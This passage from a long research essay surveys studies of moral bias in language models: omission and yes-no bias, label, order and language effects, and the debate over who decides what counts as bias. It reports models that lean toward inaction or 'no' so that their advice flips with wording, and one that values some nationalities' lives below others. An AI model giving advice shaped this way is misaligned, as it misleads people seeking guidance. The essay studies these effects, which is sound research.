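In the second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned toward "no" in both versions, so their advice reversed when the wording changed. The third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. The average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To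 Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" when you ask whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when you ask whether to stay on the call rather than help.

The models were also more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, but only when the altruistic option was to do nothing new, such as staying in a job that you hate but that helps many people. This makes the difference look less like generosity. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. According to 404 Media, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not. If the two kinds of question were equally common, the models chose altruism about 75% of the time overall.

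Maier told Dolan that the studies examined only the advice that models give, so they do not show whether it changes what people do.

### Pretraining or post-training

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Meta had trained another as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, had been trained on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not. In an abstract under the work's earlier title, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases "likely arise" from training models as chatbots.

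Centaur shows that further training does not always produce these biases. What developers reward seems to matter. Maier attributes the biases to companies training chatbots on people's opinions of good answers, which are not enough to detect the problem. A rater who sees a sensible-sounding "no" to one question cannot tell that the model would also say "no" to the reverse question.

The result for the pretrained version is harder to interpret. A model that answered almost randomly would also show no consistent bias toward "no" or toward inaction, so the absence of bias is informative only if the model's answers were otherwise stable. The comparison also covers only one family of models.

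Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on two sets of examples that teach a model to follow instructions. They repeated each combination three times with different random starting points, and call this design cross-tuning. Models trained on the same examples should have similar biases if the examples cause them, while models with the same pretraining should have similar biases if pretraining is the cause.

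The researchers measured 32 biases, 30 of them with a test that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues introduced in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2025). Each item has a neutral version and one with text added to induce the bias. For example, a manager decides how much of a budget to allocate. In the second version, she is first asked whether she intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers to the two versions gives a score from −1 to 1.

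Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction examples. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained. But models fit both groupings only weakly. On a measure of fit where 1 is the best possible score, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, grouping by instruction examples 0.03 and random grouping 0.01.

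The two studies address different questions, and their results are compatible. Itzhak and colleagues also found biases that appeared only after the second stage of training, instruction training. One example is a measure of belief bias, the tendency to let a conclusion's believability affect judgments of whether an argument is valid. It started near zero in both models, then rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo after instruction training. When the researchers swapped the instruction examples between the models, most versions of each model kept their original direction. Pretraining seems to have determined the direction of this bias, even though the bias appeared only after further training. Someone who compared T5 only before and after the second stage, as Cheung and colleagues did with Llama 3.1, would have concluded that the second stage caused the bias.

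Cross-tuning also cannot detect a bias that every kind of chatbot training adds. If both sets of examples made both models equally more likely to answer "no", that shared change would not make any two of the resulting models more alike than any other two. Itzhak and colleagues also tested mostly general decision biases rather than moral dilemmas, used fairly small models, and did not test training on human ratings, the stage Maier blames. The Llama comparison is more relevant to moral advice from chatbots, though the evidence it provides is limited.

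### What a yes or no answer contains

A model that answers "no" to two opposite questions may be biased against approving of things, toward the word "no", or toward whichever option the question lists last, as in "yes or no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities using 1,353,104 trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models ran in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning switched on. The dilemmas came mostly from the materials that Cheung and colleagues used. Each is a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule, and the main results cover 18 of them.

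The method starts from two questions about the same act, such as stealing medicine to save several patients. One asks whether the model approves of the act and the other whether it opposes it. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the model favors the act when "yes" is the answer in favor, and $p_2$ the chance when "no" is. Then

$$z = p_1 + p_2 - 1, \qquad b = p_1 - p_2$$

Here $z$ estimates the model's stance and $b$ its response habit. Both run from −1 to 1.

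Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" in 30 trials out of 100 and "no" to "Do you oppose?" in 90 out of 100. Then $p_1$ is 0.3 and $p_2$ is 0.9, so $z$ is 0.2 and $b$ is −0.6. Its answers favor stealing the medicine slightly, in 60% of trials overall, but it has a strong tendency to answer "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model opposes the theft, and one who asked only the second would conclude that the model strongly supports it. If a model consistently favored or opposed the theft and had no tendency toward either word, $p$ would be the same for both questions and $b$ would be zero.

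Huang then varied which answer the question printed first. If a model is drawn to the word "no", $b$ stays negative in both orders. If it is drawn to the last answer, $b$ changes sign when the order does. The two pulls can therefore be calculated separately:

$$\text{word} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

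Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest bias in the usual order, with a $b$ of −0.91. Its preference for the word "no" accounts for −0.70 of this, and its preference for the last answer accounts for −0.21. These figures imply that $b$ was still −0.49 when "no" came first.

This still leaves open whether the model is biased toward the word "no" or toward a negative verdict. To test this, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, as in "Answer A for yes or B for no". He varied which letter meant yes, which option came first, and whether the question asked about approving or opposing. If a model keeps choosing whichever letter means yes, whether asked about approving or opposing, it is biased toward the affirmative verdict itself, which Huang calls verdict attachment. The table shows three models without extended reasoning. A minus sign means a bias toward "no", the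 last answer or the negative verdict.

| Model | $b$ in the usual order | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 looks like a model that rejects almost everything, but it had no detectable preference for negative verdicts once the words "yes" and "no" were gone. Nearly all of its apparent bias comes from the form of the answer. (Huang warns that the figures for both Claude models rest on incomplete data.)

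GPT-5.6-Luna has the opposite problem. Its $b$ of −0.08 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it would pass a test that only reverses the question. With neutral labels, though, it strongly preferred the affirmative verdict, whether the labels were letters, numbers or symbols. On a dilemma where it otherwise leaned neither way, an attachment of 0.42 would mean favoring an act 71% of the time when favoring it required an affirmative answer and 29% when it required a negative one.

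Since "yes" is also an affirmative verdict, this preference should have shown up in the ordinary yes/no questions too. If the pulls simply add together, Luna must also have a pull of about 0.45 away from the word "yes", which hides the preference. Its answers to yes/no questions would then be fairly consistent, and the preference would matter mainly when a test or a program asks for letters or numbers. The preference also depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang rewrote the whole question in the style of Cheung and colleagues instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The larger figure is therefore good evidence about approve/oppose questions, but it does little to show a general tendency to agree.

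### Why a small bias can be misleading

The size of these pulls depends on which dilemmas the researcher chose. Huang measured each model's stance on each dilemma separately, by having it rate how acceptable the two courses were on numerical scales, worded in 24 different ways. Call this stance $\theta$, with 0 meaning that the model rates both courses equally. He then fitted the curve

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+m)/s}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-m)/s}}$$

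where $m$ is how far the form of the question pushes the model and $s$ is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes.

Suppose $m$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.1. On a dilemma where $\theta$ is 0, the model favors the act 88% of the time in one form and 12% in the other. Where $\theta$ is 0.8, it favors the act more than 99% of the time in both. The same susceptibility that reverses the model's answer to a close question has almost no effect on its answer to a settled one. A test made up of easy cases could therefore fail to detect that a model is susceptible.

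Gemini 3 Flash's overall bias was close to zero, but this may overstate its consistency, because only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it and the fitted curves suggest two large pulls in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning also had an overall bias near zero, but 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, so its low score on the yes/no questions is much better evidence of consistency. It still had a verdict attachment of 0.22 with neutral labels.

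All 23 configurations had at least one pull that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Huang calculated about a dozen pulls for each configuration without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the smaller ones are probably due to chance, but those in the table are too large for that.

Extended reasoning reduced bias in several cases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's $b$ toward zero by 0.70 and Haiku 4.5's by 0.31, and high reasoning effort roughly halved Luna's verdict attachment, to 0.22. Every pull was small for Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting. But models do not always reason when asked to. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls.

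The most practical remedy was to drop the fixed answers. Huang asked models to say in their own words what they would do, and had two other models from different companies classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they agreed with each other 99.3% of the time. Across dilemmas, the decisions closely followed the models' numerical ratings (typical correlation 0.87). So most of these models have a fairly stable stance on the dilemmas, but their answers to a single yes/no question can misrepresent it.

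### Rereading the 2025 result

Huang's findings weaken the idea that chatbot training causes the "no" bias by making models disapproving. Sonnet 4.5 was more biased toward "no" than any of the four models in the Reddit cases, and its bias came from the word "no" and its position. The same could be true of the earlier models, but Huang did not test them. He also found that the direction of the bias varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes", with a $b$ of 0.07 or 0.12 depending on its settings, and preferred the affirmative verdict when the labels were neutral.

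Huang's dilemmas do not measure omission bias, a preference for inaction, because they compare breaking a rule with following it, whichever of the two requires action. Cheung and colleagues still found omission bias after rewording their questions, which suggests that a habit of saying "no" does not explain all of it. Lee and colleagues' OMIT test cannot distinguish the bias from that habit, because answering "no" always means inaction.

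Someone who wants advice avoids the bias that comes with fixed answers if she asks an open question, such as what to do about her roommate. But if she asks instead whether she would be wrong not to help, her wording already suggests a direction, and Huang's open-ended prompts do not show how a model would respond to that.

### Labels, distractions and famous dilemmas

The labels on the options can matter even more than the words "yes" and "no". In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's 2024 Moral Machine experiment with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. With the original labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2", they found almost the same preferences as he had. When they changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", the preferences almost entirely reversed, and the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave an answer they could not use. Some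 of the unusable answers were refusals to choose who should die, which Oh and Demberg consider a good response.

A model that always chooses "(B)" can seem to have moral preferences if the scenarios are unbalanced. If option B spares the young group in 60% of scenarios and the old group in the rest, the model appears to prefer the young by 20 percentage points. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in the original scenarios. When they balanced the scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several factors and seemed to be choosing at random. The same models were highly accurate on questions with a clear moral answer. This fits Huang's finding that response habits influence close calls the most.

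*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions, options and rating scales that people had already answered. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but any tendency of a model to favor a particular position or label then counts as a moral difference between models and people. The researchers acknowledged this problem and checked for it in a supplementary analysis. Balancing the labels and positions for both groups would be better, but it would require testing people again.

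Irrelevant content may be a more serious problem than irrelevant labels. The 2026 study of distractors reported that distracting stories shift models' judgments even in unambiguous scenarios. If so, they can change answers that changing the labels would not. But neither that result nor the effect of retelling forum posts from another point of view shows whether models are more susceptible to these influences than people.

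Older models also showed the human pattern that started the debate about debunking. *A moral Turing test* gave Greene's scenarios to 30 people and two early OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. It reports that the models, like the people, accepted impersonal sacrifices more readily than personal ones. This is weak evidence of a shared bias, because the scenarios are famous and the models' training data probably included accounts of how people answer them.

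### Pattern by pattern

The results differ enough between patterns that a single answer about whether models are less biased than people would be misleading.

| Pattern | Models compared with people | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | Amplified in the four models that Cheung and colleagues tested | Older models, and some others lean toward action |
| Yes-no bias | Largely new, since people show little of it | Huang finds different causes and directions in different models |
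| Dependence on option labels | Probably new in its extreme form | The clearest case is one small model from 2023 |
| Effects of wording and point of view | Shared | Few studies use the same moral cases for both |
| Personal and impersonal harm | Shared in two early models | Famous scenarios |
| Scope insensitivity | Mixed | Most tests vary group size, not how a fixed number of lives is presented |
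| Favoring one's own country | Absent or reversed in GPT-4o | Forced choices, and unequal treatment in the other direction |
| Order of cases | Unclear | Depends on whether the model sees both cases in one conversation |

The order effect in the last row is the easiest bias for a model to avoid. People who have just condemned pushing a stranger can't forget that verdict before they judge the switch case. If a model is given each case in a new conversation, its verdict can't depend on which case came first. This advantage comes from how the model is used, and it may disappear in a long conversation about several related cases.

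In the direct comparison, the four models showed more omission bias than people did. A defender of the bias-freedom standard who thinks omission bias is an error has to say that the models judged worse in this respect. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it may be more sympathetic to the models, but would still have trouble explaining their inaction where acting broke no rule.

These entries could change quickly. Sonnet 4.5 had a large bias toward answering "no", but Sonnet 5 had a slight bias toward "yes", and Huang's panel includes no model released since the start of September 2026. Lee and colleagues added five newer models to their omission test and again found more omission bias on dilemmas where philosophical viewpoints conflict than on dilemmas chosen at random. Neither study repeats the comparison with people, so it is not known whether the newest models are still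 more reluctant to act than people are.

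## Who decides which responses count as bias

A model's preference for inaction counts against it only if someone has decided that the preference is a bias. So far, psychologists have made most of these decisions. Other people dispute some of them, often for political or religious reasons, and disagree most about whether loyalty to one's own group is a bias.

### Loyalty as a moral concern

Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, argue that psychologists have defined morality too narrowly. Their moral foundations theory traces people's moral intuitions to five psychological systems, which deal with harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. They asked 1,613 people how relevant each of 15 considerations, such as whether someone betrayed his group, was to judging right and wrong. Extreme liberals rated harm and fairness well above the rest,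 while extreme conservatives rated all five concerns about equally. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, found a similar difference in four studies using several methods.

A psychologist who recognizes only harm and fairness as moral concerns will tend to see loyalty as a distortion. Haidt and Graham examined four years of abstracts in the journal *Social Justice Research* and found that 78% dealt with fairness and 65% with harm. Only one article mentioned purity. Articles that mentioned group loyalty usually treated it as prejudice. Haidt and Graham object to dismissing a concern as bad merely because it conflicts with fairness, though they say they are not asking for articles in praise of favoritism.

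Their survey shows what people regard as moral, but people could be wrong about that. Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020), in *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition*, accuse them of "argument by assertion" for calling loyalty, authority and purity moral concerns without showing that they are. In a study of 225 students, endorsement of these three concerns correlated with a need for definite answers (0.35) and with anxiety about death (0.28), but hardly at all with empathy (0.07). Concern about harm and fairness correlated with empathy (0.38). The critics also cite studies that link the three concerns to prejudice and to blaming rape victims.

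The first part of this criticism is a debunking argument, so it depends on the moral premise that a wish for safety or certainty is a worse basis for judgment than empathy. This premise is debatable because empathy can lead people to favor one named child over many unnamed ones. The critics mention that after the London bombings of July 2005, Britons valued loyalty more and fairness less. Fear may have distorted their judgment, or the attack may have reminded them why loyalty matters.

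The link with prejudice and victim-blaming is more damaging, because many people who value loyalty would condemn both. But a correlation does not show that valuing loyalty causes either. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* also reports contrary evidence, including a study that associated the disputed concerns with less ideological polarization.

### How far concern extends

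Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, studied whom liberals and conservatives care about. In one study, 131 people divided a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 groups, from immediate family to everything in existence. More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32). In another, 263 people could hand out as many units as they liked, and the total had almost no relation to ideology (a correlation of 0.04). These results give little support to the accusation that either side cares less overall.

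Participants in the first study clicked on the ring that best represented how far their moral concern extended, so someone who clicked on the ring that includes rocks was including her family too. A heat map of these clicks is often wrongly shared online as evidence that liberals care more about rocks than about their families.

Waytz and colleagues call a preference for closer groups "parochial" and say they intend no criticism by it, but most readers will take the word as criticism. Their measure of "nationalism" is also questionable, because it is a single rating of how important it is to protect one's nation from enemies. A woman whose country fears invasion could give this the highest rating without thinking that her compatriots' lives matter more than other people's.

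Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2014) write in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* that academic psychology has lost nearly all its political diversity in 50 years. They argue that this can lead researchers to build liberal values into their questions and methods, avoid unwelcome topics, and misdescribe both liberals and conservatives. Haidt co-wrote both this paper and the one that uses the word "parochial", so being aware of the problem is evidently not enough to avoid loaded terms.

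Political uniformity among psychologists is a reason to check which responses they label as bias, but it does not show that any label is wrong. Some labels need more checking than others. Liberals and conservatives have plenty of reason to disagree about national loyalty, but no obvious reason to disagree about whether question order should affect a verdict.

### The dispute over *ordo amoris*

In January 2025, US Vice President JD Vance defended putting Americans first in a Fox News interview. He called it a Christian idea to love your family first, then your neighbors, your community and your fellow citizens, and only after that to attend to the rest of the world. He said much of the far left had inverted this order. Rory Stewart, a former British cabinet minister, called the view "less Christian and more pagan tribal". Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love",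 and asked whether Stewart really thought he owed a distant stranger as much as his own children. Vance wrote that denying that there is a hierarchy of obligations "violates basic common sense".

In February, Pope Francis wrote to the US bishops about the government's mass deportation program. He accepted that a nation may defend itself and protect its communities from violent criminals, but wrote that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests". He said that we find the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and so on a love that "builds a fraternity open to all, without exception".

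Vance and Francis could both find support in the tradition they cited. Augustine wrote that we should love all people equally but, since we cannot help everyone, should pay special attention to those whom circumstances have brought close to us. Thomas Aquinas gave priority to closer relations, but held that one should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before one's own father, if the father's need is less urgent. Neither Vance nor Francis denied that parents have special duties to their children. They disagreed about how far this example applies to fellow citizens, and about what a nation owes to outsiders in greater need.

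Graded concern also appears outside Christian and American groups. In four studies of Chinese participants, *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* found the most moral concern for family and close friends, less for fellow citizens and less still for foreigners. But participants also placed homosexual people at the outer edge with foreigners, which is a good reason not to assume that people should care about others in the order they do.

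In forced choices, GPT-4o valued American lives below foreign ones, which would fail by either side's standard. If a model values them equally, someone who wants concern to extend to everyone will welcome that, but someone who applies Vance's ordering to an American public service could call the equal treatment a bias.

### Who decides for models

Developers have to decide which responses count as bias in their models, whether or not they discuss it. Dentella and colleagues warn that developers who strengthen or weaken a cognitive bias promote "picked-out worldviews" that not everyone shares.

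Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to reach unconventional conclusions about ethics, but Claude should still keep "a very strong default toward acting in conventional, expected ways". It should especially respect basic values that most people share, such as opposition to murder and lying. If Claude's reasoning seriously conflicts with these values, it should suspect the reasoning, however convincing it seems. If Claude does come to understand ethics better than people do, Anthropic hopes it will persuade them through "legitimate dialogue and argument".

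This is a reasonable precaution, because observers can easily mistake a model that has made a new error for one that has corrected a human error, and vice versa. The drawback is that a model that has found a serious error in common moral opinion may have to keep acting on that error until people agree it is one. The rule still allows many documented biases to be removed. For example, ignoring the order of questions doesn't conflict with any basic moral value.

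OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, include a section called "Assume an objective point of view". By default, models should explain the main positions on contested moral questions without taking a side, but they should condemn clear violations of human rights such as slavery. Taking no side keeps a model from imposing a disputed verdict, but it also means the model can't improve on the verdicts people already hold. Someone at OpenAI still has to decide which questions are contested.

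Human raters also have considerable influence, though nobody asks them to define bias. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT released in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. They agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had trained the model on the preferences of a particular group, including the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. If raters prefer cautious answers, a model may become more reluctant to recommend action, even if nobody decided that it should.

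Governments have begun to set their own standards. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these requirements into their contracts.

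One of the order's examples of bias is a moral verdict by a model, which advised against misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The example is a good one, because most people on either side of American politics would probably reject that answer. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with diversity, equity and inclusion, which it treats as an ideology. A psychologist who trains a model to correct for unconscious racial bias, believing that this makes it less biased, may therefore be adding bias by the order's standard.

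Governments apply different standards. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A developer that sells the same model everywhere may therefore face several official definitions of bias.

Developers have also consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit organization, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a model and vote on each other's proposals. The two organizations selected rules that had support across groups with different opinions and trained a model on them. Neither a rule putting the common good above individual rights nor one putting individual liberty above collective welfare had enough support across groups to be selected. In 2025,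 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with its Model Spec and changed some passages. In both projects, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

### The same dilemma in another language

Developers also have to decide whether a moral standard should be the same in every language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested models on 847 conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, each in both English and Chinese. In one conflict, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it judged the case in English but supported them when it did so in Chinese.

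Li and colleagues tested nine models, varying the language of the story and the language of the written reasoning separately. Changing the reasoning language altered the share of narrators a model blamed by about 7 percentage points on average, while changing the story language altered it by about 3.5. Most models were more lenient when both languages were Chinese.

On the Reddit conflicts, changing the reasoning language and changing the story language affected roughly equal numbers of individual verdicts. On the Chinese conflicts, changing the story language affected more verdicts for most models. It still had less effect on the overall share, because more of the verdict changes canceled out. Some of those changes may also come from translation, which can alter a story's tone.

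The moral concerns that best predicted a model's verdicts, such as harm or loyalty, kept nearly the same order of importance in both languages (an average correlation of 0.88). Switching languages mainly made the models more or less severe. Li and colleagues leave the choice between consistency and local adaptation to designers and regulators. Adaptation makes sense if family obligations differ between two societies. But language is a poor guide to where someone lives, since a person writing in Chinese may have grown up in Toronto.

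*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) examines whether such differences reflect how well a country's institutions work. For example, tax evasion may seem more excusable where officials steal the revenue. Powdthavee tested six models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Ratings varied more between languages for dilemmas that only hinted at institutional failure than for dilemmas unrelated to institutions. When the dilemmas described the failure openly, ratings varied about as much as for the unrelated ones.

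This is weak evidence for the theory, because the main planned comparison, between hinting at the failure and stating it, was not statistically significant. Across all nine languages, the ratings also did not reliably vary with the quality of institutions. If the effect is real, people will disagree about whether it counts as bias. A more lenient answer in Hindi about tax evasion could reflect local knowledge or a stereotype about Hindi speakers.

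### Four rules for settling the label

There are at least four rules for deciding whether a pattern is a bias. The table shows what each would probably imply for three cases, some of them disputed. No one has applied all four rules to the same cases, so the entries are judgments based on the available evidence.

| Rule | Question order | Preferring inaction | Favoring one's own country |
|---|---|---|---|
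| Expert consensus | Bias | No consensus | Depends on the experts |
| Majority vote | Bias | Probably not a bias | Depends on who votes |
| Agreement across opposed groups | Bias | No verdict | No verdict |
| The judges' own disavowal | Bias for most people | Varies between people | Often not a bias |

Experts can agree that question order is morally irrelevant even though it affects their own verdicts. They are less likely to agree on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, which many psychologists consider a bias and many philosophers consider a defensible principle. A panel of social psychologists might also reach a consensus about national loyalty that a panel of theologians would reject. Whoever chooses the panel can therefore decide the result, a worry that Duarte and colleagues raise about psychology as a whole.

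A majority vote gives the public a say, but it cannot identify an error that most people make and would defend. It also depends on who votes. Suppose the voters fall into two groups that differ in how many of them agree with three statements:

| Statement | Group A | Group B | All voters, if A is 70% of them | All voters, if B is 70% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting question order affect a verdict is a bias | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
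| Preferring inaction is a bias | 60% | 40% | 54% | 46% |
| Favoring one's own country is a bias | 80% | 10% | 59% | 31% |

If group A is larger, the majority calls all three patterns biases, but if group B is larger, the majority calls only question order a bias, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The 2023 public-input project reduced this problem by scoring each proposal with a measure that is roughly the product of the groups' levels of agreement:

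$$\text{score} = p_A \times p_B$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of each group that agree. The scores are 0.81 for question order, 0.24 for inaction and 0.08 for national loyalty, and they stay the same whichever group is larger. A developer that serves both groups has good reason to prefer this rule, because it keeps either group from imposing its view on the other.

But the rule gives each group something close to a veto. If researchers had applied it to slaveholders and abolitionists in 1850, it would not have identified racial prejudice as a bias. The result also depends on how researchers divide people into groups, and on what a model does when the groups disagree. A model that tends to avoid acting will stay that way if no proposal to change it can win enough support.

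Disavowal avoids the veto because each person decides whether to disown an influence on her own response. Most people would probably disown the influence of question order, though nobody has run the full disavowal protocol on moral judgments. People would differ on the influence of inaction, because some accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a principle.

It is harder to predict whether people would count national loyalty as a bias. Waytz and colleagues also asked people how they would ideally divide their concern, and ideology predicted the ideal division almost as well as the actual one (correlations of 0.26 and 0.32). They conclude that both sides regard their own pattern as ideal. But the correlations don't show that each person's ideal matched their actual division. In the experiment by Bilancini and colleagues, people shared more with outsiders after being reminded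 to do what was morally right. People may therefore reject some of their favoritism and endorse the rest.

Choosing among these rules also takes a moral judgment, and anyone who tries to justify it may face a version of Rini's regress. The choice makes little difference for question order, which probably counts as a bias under all four rules, but it can decide whether favoring inaction or one's compatriots counts as a bias. A developer who trains a model to value compatriots and foreigners equally should therefore say which rule she used, because another developer could train a model to put compatriots first and also claim to have removed a bias.
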